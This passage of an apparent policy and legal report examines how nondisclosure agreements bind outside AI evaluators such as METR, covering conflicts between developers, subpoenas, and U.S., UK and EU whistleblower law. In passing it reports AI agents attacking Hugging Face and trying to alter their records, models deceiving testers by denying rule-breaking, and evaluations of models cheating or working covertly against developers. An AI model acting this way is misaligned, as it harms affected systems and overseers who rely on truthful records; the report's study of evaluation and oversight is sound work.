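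Whether a developer must approve a report seems to depend more on the type of project than on the date. OpenAI kept its right to approve METR's reports on new models from August 2025 to June 2026, but METR did not need such approval for work that was not tied to a product launch. This could be because companies are especially protective in the weeks around a launch, but nine rows are too few to tell, especially since the developer, the subject and the sensitivity of the material also vary.

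A better comparison may come soon. OpenAI says it has preliminarily agreed with METR on another test of its monitoring, broader than the one in the summer, though they have not settled its scope. METR and Redwood said in October that they expected more transparency in future evaluations. The developer and type of system would be the same as before, so if METR can tell readers what OpenAI redacts next time, a difference in what was tested would not easily explain the improvement.

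## Can an expert bound to one developer evaluate another's models?

When METR next tests OpenAI's monitoring system, it can use what it learned from the last test, and OpenAI will presumably welcome that. Using the same knowledge to test Anthropic's monitoring might breach METR's agreement with OpenAI, even if METR told Anthropic nothing about OpenAI's system.

An NDA usually allows an expert to work for a second developer but restricts what she can use from her work for the first. She may not discover how much it restricts her until she has started the second job.

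### What follows an expert to the next job

Suppose a chemist spends three weeks attacking developer A's unreleased model under a use restriction like the one in OpenAI's supplier terms. She finds that role-playing fails, but that the model answers a dangerous question hidden in a long technical document. If she starts with long documents when she attacks developer B's model, she saves three weeks by using A's information. The clause forbids that if read strictly. Yet the public has a strong interest in finding weaknesses that two companies' models share, and she is unusually well placed to find one.

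An expert bound by an agreement with developer A may not be free to use even her own test questions and scoring rules to evaluate developer B's models. She has to check both who owns them and whether they are confidential. If A owns her scoring sheet, she needs a licence to copy it. Even if she owns it, she can't show it to B if her contract with A treats it as confidential work product.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators who review several companies' systems could inadvertently pass on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and can't easily write down. For example, a tester who has read thousands of pages of one model's reasoning may get a feel for the passages that come before it cheats. She would still have that knowledge after returning the developer's laptop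 and deleting its files.

This exposes her to accusations that are hard to disprove. If she finds a flaw in B's model on her first morning, A may suspect that she knew where to look because A's model had the same flaw. Even if she found it independently, she would struggle to prove that without dated notes.

Developers act on alleged leaks to outsiders. According to thezvi, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified. The researchers were employees, not evaluators, but an evaluator who heard about the dismissals would have reason to be careful.

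While assessing how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers, which gave it knowledge that a rival would value. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said the company had redacted a lot from the published version because the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. METR's researchers presumably still know those causes. Eleven days after the report came out, OpenAI announced that METR would be one of its embedded assessors.

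An expert who has seen two developers' secrets can also reveal one by comparing them. If she says B's new model is the best she has tested at planning a cyberattack, and people know she recently worked for A, they can infer that A's unreleased model is worse. Even in a private report, if she writes that B's safeguards are weaker than others she has seen, B learns something about its rivals, though that comparison may also be the most useful part of the report.

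### A physician with 200 rubrics

Suppose a physician writes 200 grading rubrics for developer A, under terms like OpenAI's supplier terms. Each rubric lists what a good answer should contain and how many points each item earns. One rubric covers a 58-year-old woman with diabetes who feels sick and has an aching jaw. An answer earns five points for telling the woman to call an ambulance, earns two for asking when the symptoms began, and loses five for suggesting an antacid and a night's sleep. A few months later, a public institute asks the physician to assess the medical answers of developer B's model.

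She based 40 of the rubrics on cases she had already used to teach students, and she has dated slides to prove it. She wrote another 100 from published clinical guidelines. She based the other 60 on mistakes she saw A's unreleased model make.

She can reuse the teaching cases as they appear in her slides, because she knew them before the project, but she can't reuse the scoring she added for A. For the 100 guideline topics, she can go back to the guidelines and write new cases with new scoring, because A doesn't own a subject such as heart attacks in diabetic women. The new rubrics will resemble the old ones, since any competent rubric on that emergency has to reward calling an ambulance. She should therefore record which guideline each item comes from.

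The 60 rubrics based on mistakes A's model made are harder to replace. If A's model kept missing drug interactions in patients with kidney disease, she knows this is a promising place to look for errors in B's. Choosing the topic for that reason uses A's information, even if she writes every word from scratch. She could ask a colleague who has never worked for A to choose the topics, or take them from a published list of common prescribing errors. If kidney disease comes up anyway, she has a much better answer to any complaint from A.

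Writing 160 new rubrics at two hours each would take her 320 hours, or eight working weeks, before testing of B's model could begin. The institute might hire someone else or settle for 40 cases.

Starting again does have a benefit. If A trained its model on the original 200 rubrics, that model would have an unfair advantage on them, so the institute couldn't use them to compare the two developers fairly. It could use new rubrics if it also ran them on A's public model, though the physician might want to leave testing A's model to a colleague.

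Adding a licence back to her contract with A would let her use work that A owns, and adding a clause exempting general skill and memory would let her use what she learned. The table assumes a broad version of each.

| What she wants to use for B | Supplier terms as printed | With a broad licence back for research | With a clause freeing skill and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge and her old slides | Yes | Yes | Yes |
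| The 140 rubrics that contain nothing from A | Only with A's consent | Yes | She can write similar ones from memory, but not copy them |
| The 60 rubrics based on A's mistakes | Only with A's consent | Only with A's consent | Perhaps the topics, but not the text |
| What she learned about writing good rubrics | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

The research right in OpenAI's supplier terms wouldn't help the physician much, because she would still need approval to show the institute a rubric, and A could argue that the institute's fee made the use commercial. Under a broader licence, her rubrics would be confidential only if they contained A's material, and paid work for a public body would count as research. She would then have to replace 60 rubrics instead of 160, which is three weeks' work instead of eight.

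A residuals clause typically lets people use ideas and know-how they remember unaided, as long as they didn't memorise them on purpose. It would make clear that the physician may use her improved skill at writing rubrics. It usually grants no copyright licence, so she couldn't type out A's rubrics word for word.

A would probably resist a general clause of this kind because it would also let an embedded evaluator use what they remember of A's training methods. A clause limited to medical knowledge and testing skills would pose much less risk to A. Mercor's rule on reusing skills is similar to this narrower clause, while HumanSignal does the opposite by claiming its contractors' know-how.

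The institute will also ask about conflicts of interest. If a data vendor's rules forbid the physician from naming A, or if she never knew who the client was, she can say only that she helped train some company's model. That company might be B, in which case she would be grading answers she had helped to shape.

### How METR keeps its clients apart

The physician can't forget one developer's confidential information when evaluating another's models, but an organisation can assign different people to different developers. In February 2026, METR described how it does this. It gives unreleased models animal codenames such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call the developer "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers evaluating a model can generate or read its answers. They also work from a private copy of METR's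 software so that their code changes don't give anything away to colleagues.

METR labels Slack channels and documents using six confidentiality levels, so nobody has to remember how secret something is. Staff can't share a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing. New employees have one-to-one training in which a colleague asks them sensitive questions, as a stranger might at a conference, and they practise their replies. METR also logs and reviews slips and near misses.

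Some of the slips that METR warns about are easy to overlook:

- a sensitive name in a calendar entry, which then appears on the screen outside a meeting room;
- a forecast on a public prediction market about something the forecaster may know from work;
- an admission that METR does *not* have access to a particular model, since someone who hears enough denials can work out what it does have.

METR shares its own tasks, methodology and infrastructure more widely among its staff, and it eventually publishes much of this work. It can therefore give the same test to two developers' models, which the physician can't do with her rubrics.

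Keeping projects apart may prevent a researcher who discovers a new form of cheating in one company's unreleased model from warning a colleague who is testing another company's model. Separation also doesn't fully solve the problem of tacit knowledge, because people change projects. METR doesn't say in its published account whether a researcher who has worked on one developer's secret model must wait before joining an evaluation of a competitor's.

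METR also requires its staff to base any comment about developers only on public information, and to make that clear. They may say that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, or that METR found one company's model better at general autonomy tasks than another's.

METR was more cautious still in its *Frontier Risk Report*. It had studied four companies' internal models over the same few weeks, so few outsiders have been better placed to compare them. But METR wrote that it had tried "not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety", which is a loss for readers who want to know which of the four is the most careful. Protecting secrets may not have been its only reason, since METR also needs good relations with the companies.

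### The proposed ban on simultaneous placements

Even with codenames and separate teams, developers worried once evaluators began working in their offices. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded staff might take proprietary information to rivals. One person familiar with the talks said the measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch the evaluators work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

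If the companies meant that ban to cover whole organisations, it didn't last. Anthropic announced METR's placement on 15 October, and OpenAI named METR as an embedded assessor on 16 November, so METR can evidently work with both.

The two announcements don't establish that the same *person* can. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments cover "conflict disclosures and cool off periods". A cooling-off period normally means a wait before someone takes a job that might create a conflict, so some limit on individuals probably remained after the talks. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team. It could turn down a researcher who had just left Anthropic, and it wouldn't have to cite a general rule.

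The length of the wait between developers strongly affects how much embedded work an evaluator can do. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. If each of them then had to wait two months before joining another developer, they would be unavailable for embedded work a third of the time. With a six-month wait, they would be unavailable 60 per cent of the time.

A strict ban would also make evaluators more dependent on the developer they work with, because an evaluator limited to one developer at a time has no other to turn to if it ends her access. This would run against Anthropic's stated position that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, or hold equity in it.

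### Talks between OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers can also test each other's models directly. According to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic did so in the summer of 2025, using publicly available models, and described the tests on their blogs that August. According to Mint, one difference they found was that Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm. METR had avoided this kind of comparison in the *Frontier Risk Report*.

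The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that the companies had discussed testing each other's models again under a binding contract. The talks took place earlier that year, according to a summary by the Korean broadcaster SBS, *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*. Each company would have used the other's commercial models through an API, which lets software send requests to a model, and would have kept none of the other's data. A Taiwanese summary, UDN's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, adds that the proposal excluded unreleased models.

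Those terms protect secrets mainly by withholding them from testers. OpenAI's testers would have seen roughly what Anthropic's paying customers see, so they would have had little confidential information to take back to OpenAI. They also would not have seen the unreleased versions and internal records that make an embedded evaluation worthwhile.

It is unclear how the talks ended. SBS reports that a person familiar with them said it was uncertain whether the companies had completed the agreement before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Both companies declined to comment. Mint wrote in September that they were still negotiating, which doesn't match the other accounts. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that they had dropped the deal "for unknown reasons", but he relied on a summary of other people's reporting, so this is weak evidence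 that the deal collapsed. The evidence that they signed a contract is no stronger.

Ehsan suggests that lawyers might have hesitated because of the risk of distillation, and because a written warning from a rival could become evidence in court if the developer released the model anyway and it caused harm. Competition law is another obstacle. According to SBS, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had worried that cooperation among leading developers might violate it. None of this establishes what happened to the deal. An independent evaluator avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't sell a competing model.

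### Secrecy when few people have the skill

A ban on working for both developers adds to an NDA's protection by guarding against accidents and against misuse that A would never detect. This matters most when the evaluator has seen training methods or source code, and much less for the physician, who saw answers and grading instructions. The experts Hurel and colleagues consulted saw little risk that such access would reveal a developer's methods.

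The harm from barring an expert bound to one developer from evaluating another's models depends on how easily someone else could do the work. So many specialists have signed up to data vendors that a public institute can probably find another cardiologist, although not necessarily one who has written 200 rubrics. Specialists in detecting whether a model works covertly against its developer are much harder to replace, and developers tend to call on the same few organisations. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research evaluated Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Apollo now has a team inside OpenAI. If a ban kept Apollo's most experienced people away from one company, less capable examiners would test that company's models.

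A developer can also make an evaluator unavailable to other developers by buying it. Thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If the sale had gone through, other developers would have had good reason to deny Goodfire access to their models.

A short cooling-off period seems reasonable for embedded staff who have seen training methods, during which the organisation can send other people to the next developer. Any ban looks excessive for a physician who has only graded answers. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage the risk in other ways, by showing evaluators only what their task requires, recording which files they open, and having them read sensitive documents on site. These measures limit what an evaluator learns, and therefore what she could take to a competitor.

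These judgements about scarcity and risk don't rest on data. Reuters doesn't estimate how many evaluators a ban on simultaneous placements would exclude, and METR, in describing its confidentiality policy, doesn't say how often a researcher has had to sit out a project. The argument for a ban also lacks data. Charnock and colleagues say only that evaluators could transfer tacit knowledge, and they call leaks by evaluators unlikely. A public institute could start to measure the loss by counting how many experts turn down its invitations because of an earlier contract.

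## Can a nondisclosure agreement stop an expert from testifying or going to a regulator?

A virologist who has seen an unreleased model give a dangerous answer may want to tell a government about it. In the United States, her NDA can't override a subpoena, and the law protects some confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking. But the NDA still matters a great deal if a Senate committee invites her to speak without subpoenaing her, or if what she wants to report is dangerous but legal.

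The rules described here are general law, older than any statute about AI, and they vary between states. None of this is legal advice. An expert thinking of disclosing something should show her contract to a lawyer first.

### A subpoena or court order

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. If a patient sues a developer over a chatbot's advice, the patient's lawyers can subpoena a physician who tested the model. She can't refuse just because she signed an NDA, and a court can punish her for contempt if she does.

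A developer whose secrets the physician knows can ask the court to narrow the subpoena, as can anyone else "affected by" it. Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may, but doesn't have to, cancel or change a subpoena that requires "disclosing a trade secret or other confidential research, development, or commercial information". A common compromise is a protective order to keep the testimony private.

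A developer has less chance of stopping a subpoena from Congress. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), an organisation sued to block a Senate subcommittee's subpoena to its bank for its records. The Supreme Court held that the courts could not interfere with a legitimate legislative inquiry. A developer trying to stop an evaluator from answering a similar subpoena would face the same obstacle, though it could ask the committee to hear the evidence in private. A witness who refuses to answer a pertinent question commits a crime and can go to jail for up to a year.

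A subpoena overrides an expert's NDA only for the information it requires, so her main risk is disclosing more than that. If the subpoena covers her notes on one model and she hands over her notes on three, the developer could sue her over the other two.

### Why a duty to warn the company matters

Under a contract like OpenAI's researcher terms, the virologist would have to tell the developer if she received a subpoena. That duty can affect what the public learns, even when nobody disputes that she is allowed to testify.

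Suppose a state legislature subpoenas the virologist ten days before it votes on a bill. She tells the developer, whose lawyers ask for a closed session and dispute which of her notes the subpoena covers. If the dispute takes three weeks to settle, she testifies lawfully but too late to affect the vote. She may also have to pay a lawyer, while the developer already employs several.

Giving notice also reveals her identity to the company and, if an agency is investigating quietly, the existence of the investigation. A notice duty can therefore be unlawful. In 2016 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, fined the building-products distributor BlueLinx $265,000 over its severance agreements. Some of the agreements required former staff to notify the company's lawyers first when legally compelled to disclose confidential information, and made no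 exception for the SEC.

### An invitation to testify

Most witnesses at congressional hearings are invited and free to decline, so a clause that permits disclosure "required by law" doesn't help them. The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in a hearing, but it doesn't protect the witnesses they invite.

An expert invited to testify before a committee can discuss public information and her general views. To discuss confidential information, she can ask the developer for permission or ask the committee for a subpoena, which lawyers call a "friendly subpoena" because the witness wants it. The subpoena makes her disclosure compelled rather than voluntary, although she may then have to notify the developer.

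If she answers every question, the developer could sue her for breach of contract, and she could lose future work. A judge might refuse to enforce an NDA against truthful testimony to Congress, but that would depend on the judge's view of public policy.

Congress nevertheless relies on volunteers. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) records a Senate hearing that September on insiders' views of AI. The witnesses included former researchers from Google and OpenAI, and Senator Richard Blumenthal told them they had seen "firsthand how those companies dealt with safety issues". An invitation may not be enough if a committee wants this kind of knowledge from someone with a current NDA.

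### Chris Painter's testimony

METR's president, Chris Painter, testified by invitation on 30 September 2026 before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. The hearing covered attacks by AI agents, mainly the one on Hugging Face, which METR staff had helped investigate. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Painter described about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, with roughly 700 joining the attack.

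Those figures were already public in METR and Redwood's August report, and TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* had repeated them before the hearing. The article had also covered the agents' attempts to alter their records, which Painter also testified about. He could discuss all of this without revealing anything OpenAI had removed from the report.

In the opening lines of *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter says policymakers need reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems". Krishnan's account of the hearing, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026), reports that he also called for companies and the government to publish more about capabilities, safeguards and incidents. Neither those opening lines nor Krishnan's account mentions confidentiality,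 so it is unclear whether Painter held anything back.

Hawley had reason to want more than the public report. He had complained in a letter to OpenAI three weeks earlier that the company "redacted many important details", according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Painter led an organisation whose investigators had seen some of the redacted material, but as an invited witness he could not easily supply it. A subpoena to him or the investigators could have obtained it.

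METR doesn't seem to have lost access because it testified. Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor, along with Apollo Research. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had warned the same subcommittee about models that deceive people. A physician who testified about her own unpublished tests would be taking a different risk.

### Reporting a suspected crime

An expert who suspects that a developer has broken the law can report it without waiting for a subpoena. Her clearest federal protection is in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), an individual is immune from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law if she meets two conditions. She must disclose the secret "in confidence" to a government official or an attorney, and she must do it "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation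 of law". (She can also include trade secrets in a court filing if she files it under seal.)

The virologist can therefore give her lawyer a trade secret to get help reporting a suspected crime, and she doesn't have to prove that a crime took place. But this immunity doesn't cover disclosing the secret to a reporter or at a televised hearing, because neither disclosure would be in confidence.

The act also requires employers to give notice of the immunity in any contract with an employee that governs trade secrets or other confidential information. It defines "employee" here to include "any individual performing work as a contractor or consultant". The contract can refer to a separate policy that contains the notice, so the absence of a notice from OpenAI's published excerpts doesn't show that OpenAI failed to give one. If a developer gives no notice, the expert keeps her immunity, but the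 developer cannot recover its legal fees or the extra damages for wilful and malicious disclosure when it sues her under the act.

The immunity covers liability under "trade secret law" but doesn't mention breach of contract, which matters for NDAs. Suppose the virologist sends a prosecutor a trade secret and her own notes, which are confidential under the contract but have no commercial value. The act plainly protects her disclosure of the trade secret. Its text doesn't settle whether it also protects her disclosure of the notes, though a court would probably find it strange to punish her for disclosing the less valuable information.

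The immunity also doesn't stop a company from suing. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer, saying they would help him report unlawful conduct. The federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset because it didn't yet have evidence about what he had taken or how he meant to use it. An expert who relies on the immunity will probably have to prove that she met its conditions.

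Another federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), makes it a crime to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. It covers interference with a person's "lawful employment or livelihood", which could include ending a contractor's work. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company ended the work in retaliation, which would be difficult if its projects often end without warning.

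### Contracts that courts refuse to enforce

Even if no statute decides the matter, a judge can refuse to enforce an NDA. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, says a term is unenforceable if the interest in enforcing it is "clearly outweighed in the circumstances" by public policy.

*Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972) involved an outside contractor in a position much like an evaluator's. The owners of an oil well hired Sperry-Sun to survey it and made the firm promise to keep the results secret. Sperry-Sun found that the well slanted under the neighbours' land and told the neighbours, so the owners sued it for breaking its promise. The federal appeals court ruled for Sperry-Sun because enforcing the contract would have discouraged people from revealing crimes.

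Courts have been particularly reluctant to let companies keep people away from regulators. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), a drug company had settled employees' complaints on condition that they not help the federal agency that investigates workplace discrimination. An appeals court upheld an order stopping the company from enforcing the ban on communicating with the agency.

These cases don't entitle an expert to take everything she can find. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee who suspected fraud against the government copied almost eleven gigabytes of her employer's data. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, saw some merit in a public-policy exception but would not apply it to such indiscriminate copying. The virologist would be in a much better position disclosing a single answer and the date she got it than copying a folder of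 unrelated test results.

The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* argues that an NDA can deter people from coming forward even when a court might refuse to enforce it. A physician may be unwilling to risk being sued, even if they would win the case two years later.

### SEC Rule 21F-17

Experts can report possible securities violations to the SEC even if they have signed a nondisclosure agreement. SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids "any action to impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule has a narrow exception for information that comes from legal representation.

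A contract's wording can break the rule even if the company never enforces it. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for threatening, in a written statement, to discipline witnesses in internal investigations who discussed the investigations without approval. The SEC knew of no one the statement had kept from reporting. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held company, so the rule can also apply to developers that haven't yet sold shares to the public.

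The SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers also protects people outside the company. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over settlement agreements that let clients answer questions from the SEC but not contact it on their own initiative. A tester's NDA that allows compelled disclosure but not voluntary reports to the SEC might have the same fault.

The rule's main limitation is that the report must concern securities law. Suppose a developer tells investors that outside biologists found no serious weaknesses in its model, but the virologist had reported one. She could take that to the SEC as possible fraud on investors. If the developer told investors about the weakness and released the model anyway, she might be just as alarmed but have nothing to report under this rule. What developers tell investors may soon matter more, since Reuters describes Anthropic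 and OpenAI as possible candidates for major stock-market listings.

### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI

The best-known use of Rule 21F-17 against an AI developer concerned OpenAI's past exit contracts. In May 2024 the press reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign broad secrecy and non-disparagement terms or lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and promised to remove the terms from future exit contracts.

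In July, news organisations reported that lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the lawyers argued that OpenAI's agreements violated the rule because they made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. They also objected that the agreements required staff to give up the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips. The complaint concerned employees, not outside testers, although the rule's wording protects any "individual".

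The SEC does not appear to have announced any enforcement action or finding against OpenAI over the complaint. The complaint didn't prompt OpenAI's apology, which came two months earlier. Nobody has publicly settled whether the agreements broke the rule, so experts and their lawyers can use the complaint's arguments but can't cite it as precedent.

### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

An expert has the least protection when she reports a danger that doesn't seem to break any law. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its tests show that the model, with a little jailbreaking, can give very effective help to someone making a biological weapon. An employee who warns the government isn't reporting a violation of any law, so California's main whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, doesn't protect her.

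The Defend Trade Secrets Act has the same gap because it requires a suspected violation. Illinois has a broader statute, which covers employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. But ordinary whistleblower laws usually protect only employees, so a self-employed physician may not qualify. Some newer AI statutes cover reports of catastrophic risk.

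Outside those statutes, the developer can rely on the NDA. The expert's best defence is that public policy outweighs secrecy, and the *Restatement*'s test doesn't strictly require a crime. A judge would be more sympathetic to a confidential report to a health agency about a virus than to a long post on social media. Even so, her lawyer could not promise that the defence would succeed.

The expert may be wrong, however, to think that the danger breaks no law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told Hawley's subcommittee that negligence and product-liability claims might be available when AI systems cause harm, and that laws against unfair or deceptive practices might also apply. Advertising safeguards that a developer knows don't work, for example, might be unlawful deception. Liu reports that Ohm also expected "a lot of confusing case law", so an expert should get advice before deciding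 which kind of report she is making.

If she has no protected way to report what she saw, she can still help a regulator without describing it. She could advise the agency to ask every developer for answers from earlier versions of its models, as well as the version on sale. Any competent biologist could give that advice, so she wouldn't have to reveal that one developer's March version failed. But this works only if the agency can make developers comply.

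### The British rule

The United Kingdom gives workers broader protection. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer that "purports to preclude the worker from making a protected disclosure". The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. One of these is that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered", even if no one has broken a law.

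A British employee could therefore report the biological weapons risk in the American example if she chose a permitted recipient. If she goes to an official regulator, she must reasonably believe that the matter is within its remit and that her information is substantially true. The conditions for going to a newspaper are stricter.

The law defines "worker" more broadly than "employee" and includes many agency workers, so the definition may cover an annotator who works through a data vendor. It may not cover a consultant cardiologist whose own business sells advice to a developer. Section 43J wouldn't void a contract between a developer and an organisation such as METR, because neither is the other's worker.

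Witnesses before parliamentary committees have a separate protection, parliamentary privilege, which prevents courts from holding them liable for their evidence even if they came voluntarily. Experts invited to testify before an American committee have weaker protection.

A void clause can still discourage people from speaking up if they think it is valid. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that former employees told the Commons business committee about contractual restrictions and financial pressures that discourage staff from raising concerns. The committee listed insufficient protection for whistleblowers among ten weaknesses in British safeguards.

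### Investigators with the power to compel

An expert who is free to tell a regulator everything still knows only what the developer showed her. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI made this argument about the Hugging Face attack. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports them saying that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and hire outside experts such as METR.

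Arnold and Llerena base their proposal on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The board can issue subpoenas, question employees and require airlines to preserve wreckage. They would limit an AI version to serious incidents, set clear triggers for an investigation, give some confidential information legal protection, and put one agency in charge so that companies don't face several investigations at once.

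Congress's experience with OpenAI supports them. House members asked OpenAI for its incident logs by 24 August 2026, and the company provided only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Representative Greg Casar complained that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined Hawley's invitation to the September hearing.

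It is also possible to get information without consent. TechSpot reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. But Hugging Face couldn't learn from the attack on its systems what OpenAI's staff knew at the time. Congressional committees and some regulators can already issue subpoenas. Arnold and Llerena make the narrower claim that no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident, and a committee with a few staff and many other duties can't easily supply that expertise.

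Developers might show outside evaluators less if such an agency existed, since investigators could later question the evaluators. Developers already run that risk, because an NDA does not protect an evaluator from a subpoena. Congress could make developers less reluctant to share information by copying another aviation rule, which bars the use of the safety board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages.

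Investigators can also demand the material from the developer rather than the evaluator. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report on how AI was speeding up the company's research. He gave Anthropic a week to hand it over or justify each redaction. METR had told readers that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Because Byrne asked Anthropic, which had the right to release that evidence, METR didn't have to break its agreement.

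## Do the whistleblower laws written for AI cover contractors and outside testers?

California's whistleblower law for AI companies leaves out most contractors and outside testers. A bill in Congress would protect contractors, but probably not the staff of an evaluation organisation such as METR. European Union law covers more kinds of worker than either, although it may not help an American who tests an American model from home.

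AI whistleblower laws can forbid a developer from retaliating against an expert, such as by dismissing her, ending her contract or cutting off her access to a model. They can also stop the developer from suing her for breaking an NDA. Some experts need one protection much more than the other. A developer can no longer dismiss a virologist whose project has ended, but it can still sue her. METR depends on developers for access, so it needs protection from retaliation more.

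The table compares the main texts. Its federal row relies on *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people inside AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. Both groups want stronger whistleblower protection.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Effect on an NDA | Main remedies |
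|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI rules | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to act | The developer may not sign or enforce one that prevents the report | Injunction and legal fees, on top of other state remedies |
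| California's general law, section 1102.5 | All employees | Any violation of law, including SB 53 | A government agency, a superior, a colleague with power to act, or a public body holding an inquiry | Bans silencing rules and policies | Private lawsuit; fine of up to $10,000 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A breach of federal law involving AI, or a substantial and specific danger | The Attorney General, regulators, police, Congress or a superior | The employer can't enforce it against a protected report | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation |
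| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to AI by the AI Act | Workers, self-employed people, and staff of contractors and suppliers, among others | Breaches of the AI Act | The organisation, the authorities and, in some cases, the public | No liability for a disclosure she reasonably thought necessary | Set by each member state |

### How California dropped contractors

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Outsiders can't easily tell which developers qualify. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to qualify in January 2026. More developers have probably passed that threshold since, but a tester may have to guess whether the law applies to the developer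 whose model she tests.

California's SB 53 originally dealt with a public computing cluster and protections for people who report "critical risks", according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing. The Institute for Law & AI reviewed an early version that covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, and called its scope "close to ideal". In mid-2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still described protections for "employees and contractors".

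By September, SB 53's whistleblower protections no longer covered contractors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among changes made to meet opponents' concerns, along with dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* adds that early drafts also covered board members, and that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

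The final law protects only a "covered employee", meaning an employee "responsible" for judging or handling the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this could cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only a few people on a safety team, and courts may have to decide which.

One change, the addition of the word "contract" to the final text, did help whistleblowers. The early draft banned any "rule, regulation, or policy" that stopped people from reporting, and the Institute for Law & AI warned that this probably wouldn't cover an NDA with one person. Under the final text, a developer can't enforce an NDA against a covered employee who makes a protected report, so she is protected from a lawsuit as well as from dismissal.

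### The catastrophic-risk threshold

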